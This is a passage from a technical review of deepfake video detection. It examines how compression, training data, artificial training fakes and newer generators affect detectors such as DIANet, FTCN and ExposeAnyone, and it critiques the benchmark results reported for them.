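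The data are also very unbalanced. Rashidi and colleagues used 588 fake videos and 32 real ones, so a program that called every video fake would be right 94.8% of the time, while their network reached 94.2%. A test set of 15% of these videos contains about five real ones, too few to tell whether the network recognises real faces.

Other robustness tests use only mild compression. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents a detector for fully generated videos that keeps its average AUC above 92% at an H.264 setting of 28. The typical step size at that setting is 16, a quarter of the step on LQ, so by the arithmetic above a patch has to change by only 2 levels for the encoder to record it, compared with 8 on LQ.

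### How much depends on the training data

A detector trained only on HQ video has had no examples of genuine faces with the jumps and floating textures of LQ video. Its worse performance on LQ could come from this gap in training or from the loss of the evidence itself. More varied training data can fix only the gap in training.

Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, separated them for frame-based detectors. They re-encoded the FF++ videos at compression settings 28, 32 and 36, which made six levels together with the raw videos and the standard versions at 23 (c23) and 40 (c40). They trained some networks on c23 alone and others on all six levels. The table gives video-level AUC in percent. FreqNet looks for traces in the fine detail of an image, F3-Net is a partial reimplementation, and EfficientNet-B0 is a small general-purpose image network.

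| Detector | Training videos | Tested on c23 | Tested on c40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | c23 only | 98.7 | 76.8 |
| F3-Net | c23 only | 99.2 | 86.0 |
| XceptionNet | c23 only | 99.4 | 86.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | All six levels | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| XceptionNet | All six levels | 98.7 | 96.8 |

The three published detectors lose 12.8 to 21.9 points at c40 when trained on c23 alone. XceptionNet loses about two when trained on mixed compression levels. For EfficientNet-B0, mixed training raised AUC at c40 by an average of 9.75 points over three runs (95% interval 7.2 to 12.4). Most of the loss at c40 therefore came from compression the detectors had not seen in training, and single frames still contain enough evidence for a detector to reach the mid-90s.

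That gain is almost five times what the cross-reference module added to DIANet on LQ. The comparison is not quite fair, because DIANet had already trained on LQ in that test and its scores are frame-level. But a network with no information about neighbouring frames reached about the same AUC on LQ as DIANet, so a high score on LQ is weak evidence that a detector uses inconsistencies between frames.

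A detector with an AUC in the mid-90s still makes many errors. When Aliyev and Rustamov set the threshold so that EfficientNet-B0 flagged 5% of real c40 videos as fake, it caught 81.4% of the fakes. They chose the threshold on the same 140 real videos they used for testing, so performance on new videos could be worse.

### The effect of training settings

Aliyev and Rustamov had set out to test a more elaborate network, CAFRL, which added two streams that analyse frequency content, a part that estimates the compression level, and a training penalty that pushes the features to be the same at every level. At c40 it scored 92.2%, 3.7 points below the plain EfficientNet-B0, although both were trained on the same six compression levels and CAFRL had three times as many weights.

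They then checked their experiment and found eight defects, four of which had put the frequency streams at a disadvantage. When they removed the penalty and trained the rest of CAFRL with the same settings as the plain network, CAFRL scored 95.86% and the plain network 95.90%. The main image network's original learning rate was 20 times lower, and restoring it reduced the score by 4.1 points in one run and by an average of 3.1 points in two more.

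A single training setting can therefore change the score at c40 by more than DIANet's cross-reference module does, which is one more reason to give less weight to DIANet's lead over XceptionNet on LQ. Even the module's own two-point gain is somewhat uncertain, because the best learning rate might depend on whether the module is present.

The type of compression in the training data also mattered. Many researchers imitate low quality by saving individual frames as JPEGs. Aliyev and Rustamov trained EfficientNet-B0 on JPEG frames with the same average pixel error as the H.264 versions. Training on real H.264 instead raised the AUC at c40 by 7.5 points. They caution that equal average error does not mean equal distortion, since the error varied much more from frame to frame with H.264.

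This result probably matters even more for temporal detectors, which Aliyev and Rustamov did not test. JPEG compresses each frame separately, so it never repeats a patch of skin for 32 frames and then makes it jump, as video compression can. A temporal detector trained on JPEG frames would learn a kind of flicker that real uploads do not have.

Training on every compression level is not strictly necessary. EfficientNet-B0 kept about 88% of its gain at c40 when its training data stopped at setting 36, although the interval runs from 75% to 103%. In a separate analysis, adding c40 data raised AUC by 1.9 points.

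The improvement did not carry over to all other footage. On DeepFakeDetection, the face swaps that Google and Jigsaw released in 2019, the networks with mixed training still lost 13 to 19 points between c23 and c40. On a sample of 1,000 DFDC videos, EfficientNet-B0 scored 11.7 points lower after mixed training than after training on c23 alone. Aliyev and Rustamov treat the DFDC result as exploratory and do not explain it. One possibility is that the network learned how compression changes FF++ faces in particular.

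Perelli, Micheletto and colleagues (2026), in *Robust deepfake detection in compressed videos with scalable network strategies*, used a form of mixed training that needs less storage. For each video, they picked two encoding settings at random between 15 and 45, then trained on 100 frames from the original and from each of the two copies. Encoding every video at all 31 settings would take about 15 times as much storage. Over many videos, the training data still covers the whole range.

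Perelli and colleagues' network has a second output that estimates the compression level, and they report that this lets a small network outperform deeper ones without it. The estimate could help the network attribute a blurred border to compression when the rest of the picture is equally blurred. CAFRL also estimated the compression level, but it had no detectable advantage over the plain network after training with matched settings. The two designs use the estimate differently, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

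None of these experiments tests whether a second frame still helps once the training data cover many levels of compression, which is the main question about frame comparison. This could be tested by training DIANet on all six levels twice, once with an actual reference frame and once with a copy of the target frame in its place. If the performance gap between the two versions stayed the same or grew from c23 to c40, the evidence between frames would be robust in Hu and colleagues' sense.

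### Cues that might survive compression

Some detectors use cues that compression should damage less than skin texture. *Compressed Deepfake Video Detection Based on 3D Spatiotemporal Trajectories* (2024) describes one that tracks the face's motion over time and analyses the resulting paths. Landmark software can usually find the mouth in a blurred video, so the path of the lips should remain measurable after the encoder has removed the texture.

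Landmarks become less exact on low-quality video. In Aliyev and Rustamov's experiment, the landmarks in the H.264 and JPEG versions of the same frames differed by 1.35 pixels on average at c40. Errors of that size are small compared with the movement of an opening mouth, but not compared with the jitter of a swapped face. They would also make DIANet's boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth less steady.

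*UMCL* (Lai, Jian and colleagues, 2025) combines landmark motion with a general description of the face's content and the pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, which a face-swapping tool may not reproduce. Lai and colleagues describe the pulse signal as robust to compression and report better results than earlier methods across compression rates. The pulse result is surprising because these colour changes are usually smaller than the 2-level flicker that LQ erases in the example above. Averaging over a large area of skin could recover part of the signal, but only if the encoder keeps some of the changes.

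*Detecting Low Quality Deepfake Videos* presents a network that extracts features with 3D convolutions, then applies attention separately within frames and over time. The researchers say this separation preserves stable temporal cues in compressed video, and they report higher accuracy than existing methods, particularly on low-quality inputs. As with DIANet, higher accuracy on low-quality video does not show that the temporal cues are responsible.

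Compression removes fine texture and leaves large movements, which depend heavily on what the person is doing. Detectors for low-quality video may therefore be especially prone to mistaking behaviour for manipulation, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. LipForensics, which did best under compression in Kim and colleagues' test, is also among the detectors that Cascone and colleagues found to rate silent people as more fake.

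### What the two grades of FF++ leave out

HQ and LQ are two quality levels, both produced by a single pass of one codec. Videos that circulate online vary in other ways.

**Repeated uploads.** *Impact of Video Processing Operations in Deepfake Detection* (2023) points out that a deepfake may be compressed several times before it spreads, and that users also filter, flip and stretch videos. Each compression rounds the image data again. If the platform resizes the video in between, the next encoder's blocks no longer line up with the old ones, and the old block edges become part of the picture. The FF++ source videos came from YouTube, so the original footage had already been through lossy compression once, while the synthetic faces had not. A detector trained on FF++ could learn to use this difference, which would disappear from a fake after several uploads.

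**Platform settings.** YouTube and Facebook do not publish their exact encoder settings. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) estimates these settings and the amount of resizing from a small set of uploaded videos, then applies the estimates to other videos. Detectors fine-tuned on these imitated uploads performed about as well as detectors trained on real uploads. This makes it much easier to prepare a detector for a particular platform, but the estimates would need updating whenever the platform changes its settings. The test used FF++ videos, so the benefit may not extend to other fakes.

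Compression for the web can also lower the frame rate. If a platform drops every second frame, the pixel that cycles through the values 100, 102, 100 and 98 either stays at 100 or alternates between 102 and 98, so its flicker vanishes or becomes stronger depending on which frames remain. Raising the rate from 24 to 30 frames per second by simple conversion repeats every fourth frame, so a genuine face freezes for an instant six times a second. About three in five runs of four consecutive frames would then contain a repeated frame.

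**Other codecs.** Many platforms now use VP9 or AV1, which predict frames differently and use different block sizes. Aliyev and Rustamov tested their networks on H.265 and AV1 only as an exploratory check, and warn that their advice on training data covers only single-pass H.264. A new codec produces flicker that a detector hasn't been trained on, just as the networks trained only on c23 hadn't been trained on LQ. For a temporal detector, this flicker appears in the same frame differences that are supposed to reveal the fake.

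## Do the cues carry over to fakes the detector was not trained on?

Hu and colleagues also trained DIANet on FF++ and tested it on the face swaps in Celeb-DF v2. DIANet's frame-level AUC was 70.4%, compared with 65.5% for the best version of XceptionNet. It misranked 29.6% of pairs of real and fake frames, about 25 times the share it misranked on HQ videos from FF++.

Later detectors have done much better on the same collection. FTCN scored 86.9%, and the frequency detector of Kim and colleagues scored 89.7%. In *Generalizing Deepfake Video Detection with Plug-and-Play*, Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached 94.7% with a network built on a pretrained image model. These three figures are video-level, though, so part of their lead over DIANet comes from how the scores were calculated.

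*Celeb-DF++* shows the size of that part, because it reports both scores for one run of XceptionNet on Celeb-DF v2, 74.0% at frame level and 81.6% at video level. Averaging therefore adds 7.6 points, and the 8.5 points between 65.5% and 74.0% presumably come from differences in training and preprocessing. If averaging helped DIANet as much, it would score about 78%, below the 81.6% of the newer XceptionNet run. No one seems to have published DIANet's actual video-level score.

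### Training on artificial errors

A detector trained on fakes from four manipulation tools can learn patterns specific to those tools. The main recent remedy is to create training fakes by giving real videos a kind of error that many tools produce.

Yan and colleagues chose an error they call facial feature drift, in which the eyes, nose and mouth shift slightly or change shape between two consecutive frames of a fake, even though the head is almost still. They attribute this to randomness in the generator, because they say a neural network is not a deterministic function. That is doubtful for an autoencoder, which after training always gives the same output for the same input. Small differences between successive inputs, such as noise or landmark errors, are a more likely cause. The drift looks the same in either case, so the method does not depend on the explanation.

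Their video-level blending imitates the drift in a real video:

1. For each frame, the program draws a small random rotation, change of scale and shift, and applies them to get a warped copy of the frame.
2. For each facial region, such as the eyes, eyebrows, nose or mouth, it computes a mask that equals 1 at the region's landmarks and falls to 0 at a set distance.
3. It mixes the warped copy with the original frame according to the mask.
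4. It adds up the mixtures for all the regions, using weights that sum to 1.

For a pixel at distance s from the nearest landmark of region r, this gives

M_r = 1 − min(s / d_r, 1)

I′_r = M_r I_warp + (1 − M_r) I

I′ = Σ α_r I′_r

where I is the original frame, d_r the set distance and α_r the weight of the region. The draws are new in every frame, so the facial features wobble while the forehead and most of the cheeks stay as they were.

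The result is fainter than the warp itself. For example, with a set distance of ten, a pixel four pixels from the edge of an eye has a mask value of 0.6. Its brightness is 100 in the original and 180 in the warped copy, because the eyelid has moved across it. The mixture for the eyes is 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 100 = 148. If there are four regions with equal weights and the other three masks do not reach this pixel, the final value is 0.25 × 148 + 0.75 × 100 = 112. Blending therefore reduces the change from 80 levels to 12, which makes the blended clips hard training examples.

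Judging by the equations, each frame in these clips mixes two misaligned copies and so has a faint double edge, although Yan and colleagues describe the clips as free of spatial artefacts. A detector could learn the double edge instead of the wobble.

Yan and colleagues build the network, the other half of their method, by inserting small modules called spatiotemporal adapters into CLIP, the pretrained image model that DFD-FCG also uses. In each adapter, one set of filters covers neighbouring positions within a frame, and another covers a single position over three, five or seven frames. Cross-attention then lets the features from each set draw on those from the other. Training changes only the added parts, which have about 46 million weights, compared with 307 million in CLIP. The network processes eight consecutive frames at a time.

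The ablation adds the two parts one after the other. The figures are video-level AUC in percent after training on FF++. WildDeepfake is a collection of fakes from the internet.

| Version | Celeb-DF v2 | WildDeepfake |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 90.0 | 79.4 |
| With the adapter | 92.6 | 84.2 |
| With the adapter and video-level blending | 94.7 | 84.8 |

Blending adds 2.1 points on Celeb-DF v2 but only 0.6 on WildDeepfake, where nearly all the gain comes from the adapter. Part of the adapter's gain may not come from temporal cues. Judging by the parameter counts, training changed all the weights in the plain CLIP detector but left CLIP unchanged in the adapter version, and keeping a large pretrained model unchanged can itself help with unfamiliar fakes. When Yan and colleagues replaced the cross-attention with a simple sum of the two sets of features, the complete detector's score on Celeb-DF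 v2 fell to 88.6%, below CLIP alone.

The pretrained model contributes more to performance on unfamiliar fakes than any method of comparing frames. On Celeb-DF v2, a ResNet-34 scored 74.2% by itself and 82.9% with adapters and blending, while CLIP alone scored 90.0%.

Yan and colleagues also tested a video made by repeating one picture, and the temporal filters correctly gave no output. On an ordinary clip, the same filters responded to mouth movement. This is reasonable for a motion filter, but it also causes the bias against silent people.

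### Smoother artificial fakes

FakeSTormer, the detector in *Vulnerability-Aware Spatio-Temporal Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection*, also trains on artificial fakes, but its designers took the opposite approach to flicker. They start from self-blended images, which are made by slightly altering a copy of a real face and blending it back onto the same frame. Doing this separately for each frame would make the altered area jump around, so FakeSTormer draws the blending settings once, for the first frame, and reuses them for the rest of the clip. It also interpolates the landmarks between frames so that the blended area moves smoothly.

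What changes over time in these clips is subtle. The program gives each small patch of the face a "vulnerability" value B, which marks where blending artefacts are likely, and computes how much it changes between consecutive frames:

D(t) = | B(t) − B(t − 1) |

One output of the network predicts D, the size of the change in a patch's value between frames. A patch whose value drops from 0.9 to 0.4 as the head turns has a D of 0.5. Another output estimates how strong the artefacts are in each frame, and a third classifies the clip. On test videos, the predicted changes cluster around the blending border.

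The researchers measured what the artificial fakes contribute by training two standard video networks from scratch, either on one FF++ manipulation type or on self-blended videos alone. NeuralTextures was the best single type to train on. The table gives AUC in percent, and the average covers six collections, including FF++.

| Network and training fakes | Celeb-DF v2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet, NeuralTextures | 63.7 | 67.2 |
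| 3D ResNet, self-blended videos | 85.9 | 79.6 |
| TimeSformer, NeuralTextures | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| TimeSformer, self-blended videos | 89.5 | 85.3 |

These are large gains against a weak baseline. The comparison leaves out training on all four FF++ types together and training on self-blended frames without the smoothing steps, so the improvement could come mostly from a varied supply of blending flaws, which a frame-based detector can also use. The complete FakeSTormer reached 92.4% on Celeb-DF v2 and 96.9% on swaps made by a diffusion model. It averaged 87.8% over six unfamiliar datasets, and changing only how the program rescales D lowered this to 84.8%.

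Yan and colleagues trained their network on self-blended clips with fixed settings, which contain blending flaws but no wobble, and it scored 90.2% on Celeb-DF v2. It scored 94.7% with video-level blending and 95.1% with both. The wobble seems to help, at least in a network with temporal filters.

*Beyond Flicker* (Cobo, Valle and colleagues, 2025) moved further from texture. Its program breaks the movement of facial landmarks into basic motions, disturbs the natural links between them and morphs real faces to follow the altered motion. In a real smile, for example, the cheeks rise as the corners of the mouth spread. A clip in which these movements are not coordinated can still be smooth from one frame to the next.

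### Frame-based rivals

Two of the strongest competitors, Forensics Adapter and Effort, adapt CLIP to classify single frames rather than compare them. *Celeb-DF++* reports video-level scores on Celeb-DF v2 of 95.7% for Forensics Adapter and 93.8% for Effort, compared with the 94.7% that Yan and colleagues reached with eight frames.

Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026) made a broader comparison in *ExposeAnyone*, running 20 existing detectors on four collections. DF-TIMIT is an early set of face swaps, KoDF is a Korean collection from which they used only the reenacted faces, and IDForge contains fakes of 53 well-documented people. The table gives video-level AUC in percent for some of the detectors.

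| Detector | What it processes | DF-TIMIT | DFDC-preview | KoDF | IDForge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | Mouth over time | 96.7 | 69.9 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 88.9 |
| FTCN | Face over time | 99.9 | 61.2 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| AltFreezing | Face over time | 99.8 | 69.3 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 90.3 |
| DFD-FCG | CLIP features over time | 99.0 | 90.0 | 97.4 | 77.6 | 91.0 |
| SBI | Single frames | 84.7 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 80.9 | 85.5 |
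| Effort | Single frames, through CLIP | 95.0 | 92.9 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| Forensics Adapter | Single frames, through CLIP | 97.3 | 94.0 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 90.3 |

Temporal and frame-based detectors have similar averages but make their mistakes on different videos. The three temporal detectors without CLIP score only 61% to 70% on DFDC-preview, where the frame-based ones score 88% to 94%. The reduced frame rate of some DFDC-preview clips may hurt detectors that rely on a particular timing between frames. On IDForge, the same three temporal detectors lead by 7 to 15 points. DFD-FCG, which uses both CLIP and temporal cues, has the highest average but the lowest score on IDForge, so combining them does not guarantee the strengths of both.

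### Generators that make the frames together

All the methods built on drift or flicker assume that the tool makes frames more or less separately, but many newer generators do not. Some diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step, generate a whole clip at once. Other systems, such as Ditto and Float, first generate a single sequence of motion codes for the whole clip. They still render the frames one at a time, but they make each one from its motion code and the same portrait.

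In the earlier example of persistent errors, the typical difference between the errors of two frames ten apart was 1.14σ. If joint generation raises the correlation between those errors to 0.99, the same formula gives 0.14σ, an eighth as much, even though each frame is as flawed as before. A frame-based detector would then lose no accuracy. No study here measures these correlations in current generators, so the only evidence is indirect, from detector scores.

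*Celeb-DF++* has the widest range of tools, with 22 generators and 53,196 fakes. Eight of the tools swap faces, seven reenact them and seven animate a portrait to match recorded speech. All 24 detectors in the benchmark score single frames, so it tests competing methods more than the temporal cues. After training on FF++, their average video-level AUC falls from 80.9% on Celeb-DF v2 to 73.8% on the new set. The detectors that do best on Celeb-DF v2 fall furthest. Forensics Adapter drops from 95.7% to 75.1%, while XceptionNet loses only 2.5 points. Effort scores highest on the new set, at 85.1%.

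Performance depends heavily on the kind of fake. In another test, eight detectors were trained only on the face swaps in the original Celeb-DF. One of them, Effort, averaged 96.4% on the seven newer face-swapping tools, 86.2% on reenactment and 70.6% on speech-driven portraits. It scored close to chance on SadTalker (48.8%) and EchoMimic (54.6%). Averaging across frames lowered these two scores, which were 57.5% and 59.6% at frame level. EchoMimic is a diffusion system, but SadTalker uses an older 3D face model, so the difficulty is not confined to the newest architectures.

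*Fair Talking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only speech-driven portraits. It contains 2,964 real videos and 23,712 fakes from eight generators, five of them diffusion systems. Wu and colleagues tested 17 published detectors without retraining them, and 15 scored below 72%. SBI, which classifies single frames and was trained on self-blended images, scored highest at 81.0%, followed by AltFreezing at 76.8%, Effort at 71.2%, DFD-FCG at 70.2% and FTCN at 64.7%. Forensics Adapter and XceptionNet both scored 59.7%. LipForensics scored 59.6%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the increasingly coherent lip movements of modern generators.

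TALL had an AUC of 35.8% but the highest accuracy, 88.5%. The test set had eight fakes for every real video, so labelling every video fake would give an accuracy of 88.9%.

#### Training on the new fakes

An obvious response is to train detectors on fakes from the new generators. When Wu and colleagues did so, FTCN scored 99.5% on other videos from the benchmark, and XceptionNet, TALL and Forensics Adapter did at least as well. In this standard test, each fake animates a photograph of someone who does not appear in the real videos. Wu and colleagues then made a version in which each fake shows the same person as a real video, with the same speech.

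| Detector | Standard test | Same people, real and fake | 126 newly filmed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 99.98 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| FTCN | 99.5 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| TALL | 99.9 | 46.4 | 45.9 |
| Forensics Adapter | 99.99 | 54.5 | 50.2 |

All four detectors fell to about the level of guessing or below it. Wu and colleagues conclude that they had probably learned to recognise identities. Sharpness or compression could also reveal the source, because the portraits in the standard set come from high-quality photographs and the real videos come from video datasets. The matched test removes much of that difference as well.

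FTCN's result is the most informative one for frame comparison. Its design favours changes over time, and its training data included thousands of fakes from the same generators used in the test. Yet it learned nothing that worked once a video's source no longer revealed whether it was fake. The fakes may still contain mismatches between frames, which FTCN could have missed if movement was not the easiest way to separate real videos from fake ones. Training on matched pairs would better test whether usable temporal traces remain.

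The shortcut also casts doubt on results from training with several generators. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* that it is idealistic to expect a detector trained on limited fakes to cover entirely unseen ones, and they favour large training sets from many sources. Wu and colleagues trained detectors on seven of eight generators and tested them on the one left out. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of real videos, Forensics Adapter caught more than 85% of the fakes from every left-out generator except Float. But these tests used the standard, unmatched videos, so the photographs could explain much of the success.

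#### Detectors and people on the same clips

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared ten frame-based detectors with 271 people. Each person watched 20 silent five-second clips and rated how real they looked. The detectors' mean AUC ranged from 49.7% to 72.5%, and people reached 93.1%. The human figure is higher than a typical individual's would be, because it uses the average of about 17 people's ratings for each clip.

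Different fakes were hard for people and for detectors. On AniFaceDiff, a diffusion system, the ten detectors averaged 48.7%, while people scored 99.4%. Hasan and colleagues argue that diffusion fakes are inherently harder for detectors because they lie closer to real footage, but in their own results the detectors did best, averaging 75.8%, on FADM, which is also a diffusion system.

The clips had no sound, so people could judge only by the picture and its movement. Their success shows that visible evidence remained, though the study does not establish whether it was in the movement or in single frames. Testing a temporal detector on the same clips would have been useful.

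### Checking whether a person moves like themselves

ExposeAnyone, a detector by Shiohara and colleagues, checks whether the face in a video moves the way a particular person's face moves, instead of looking for generation errors. It needs trusted footage of that person and does not train on fakes.

The program first reduces each frame to 53 numbers, 50 for expression and three for the position of the jaw, using a standard 3D face model called FLAME. Skin texture, lighting and the shape of the face all drop out. A clip of eight seconds at 25 frames per second becomes 200 sets of 53 numbers. The rest works in three steps:

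1. A diffusion model trains on 445 hours of video of people talking and singing. It receives the speech and a noisy version of the 53 numbers over time, and learns to predict the noise.
2. For each person to be protected, the program adds a small set of weights, about 528,000, and trains only those on the reference footage. This takes 15 minutes for eight videos.
3. To judge a suspect video, the program adds noise to its facial movements and lets the model predict that noise twice, with and without the person's weights.

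The score is the ratio of the two errors:

A = (average error with the person's weights) / (average error without them)

The error with the person's weights is divided by the error without them because some speech is harder to predict than other speech. Suppose a quick, lively sentence gives errors of 1.8 with the weights and 2.0 without, and a calm one gives 0.9 and 1.0. The raw errors differ by a factor of two, but the ratio is 0.9 for both. If the person's weights don't help predict an impostor's movements, the ratio stays near 1. In the experiments, the ratio separated real from fake, but neither error did so alone.

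On the four collections in the table above, ExposeAnyone averaged 95.2%, compared with 91.0% for DFD-FCG. Leaving out the audio lowered the average only to 93.7%, so most of the evidence comes from how the face moves rather than whether the movement fits the words. If the program estimates the shape of the face separately in every frame, errors in shape affect the expression numbers, and the AUC on DFDC-preview falls from 93.5% to 46.8%.

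#### The Sora 2 videos

Shiohara and colleagues also made a test set with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, which can insert people who have made their likeness available. They found three suitable public figures and collected 12 real and 12 generated clips of each, with similar scenes and the same speech. ExposeAnyone's average AUC was 94.4%. The supplement to *ExposeAnyone* (2026) has the full list of competitors, from which these come:

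| Detector | What it uses | AUC on Sora 2 clips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AltFreezing | Face over time | 27.3 |
| FTCN | Face over time | 40.3 |
| SBI | Single frames | 47.2 |
| DFD-FCG | CLIP features over time | 48.6 |
| Effort | Single frames, through CLIP | 67.8 |
| B-Free | Single images, trained to spot diffusion output | 71.3 |
| ID-Reveal | Facial motion, with reference footage | 81.0 |
| ExposeAnyone | Facial motion, with reference footage | 94.4 |

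AltFreezing's 27.3% means it gave the real clip the higher fake score in 73% of pairs. This may be because genuine web footage has compression flicker and abrupt movements, while Sora 2's output is smoother. A detector that treats roughness over time as a sign of manipulation would then tend to give real clips higher fake scores. Nobody has tested this explanation on these clips.

ID-Reveal (2021) also uses reference footage, and it beats every detector that doesn't. Having footage of the person seems to account for much of the advantage, although POI-Forensics, another reference-based method, reached only 52.6%.

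The test is small. Each person's score is based on 144 pairs of one real and one fake clip, so a single pair changes it by 0.7 points. The 12 real clips come from only four source videos. The three scores were 98.6%, 84.7% and 100%.

In *Researchers develop new method for detecting manipulated videos*, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics reported a detection accuracy above 95% and said the method identified almost 95% of the Sora 2 fakes. Both numbers are AUCs, not accuracies. With a threshold set from eight real videos of each person, accuracy on KoDF was 86.4% to 90.9%, depending on how strict the threshold was, compared with 86.8% for AltFreezing. The institute also said about 60 seconds of footage is enough to adapt the model to a person, but the Sora 2 test used 40 eight-second clips for each person, more than five minutes in total.

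Because the method ignores texture, it loses only 2.0 points under heavy compression, while AltFreezing loses 36.7. However, it takes about 46 seconds to judge eight seconds of video, its scores become less stable when the person is silent, and it cannot assess videos of strangers. It would also lose its advantage if a generator learned a person's mannerisms as well as their looks, which is plausible for public figures with hours of footage online.

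### Wholly generated video

Comparing consecutive frames also helps detect videos that are entirely synthetic, not only those with a fake face. The detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection*, from November 2026, passes a clip through a video autoencoder, subtracts the result from the original and applies learned filters to three successive frames of the difference. A simpler method computes x_t − 2x_{t−1} + x_{t−2} for each pixel, which is zero when brightness changes at a steady rate. That method scored 86.5% on videos from the generator Gen-2 and 61.7% on ModelScope, while the learned filters scored 99.8% and 99.0%. A version that classified each frame separately did worse on average, so the order of the frames helps here. However, both generators date from 2023, and their temporal flaws are easier to see than Sora 2's.
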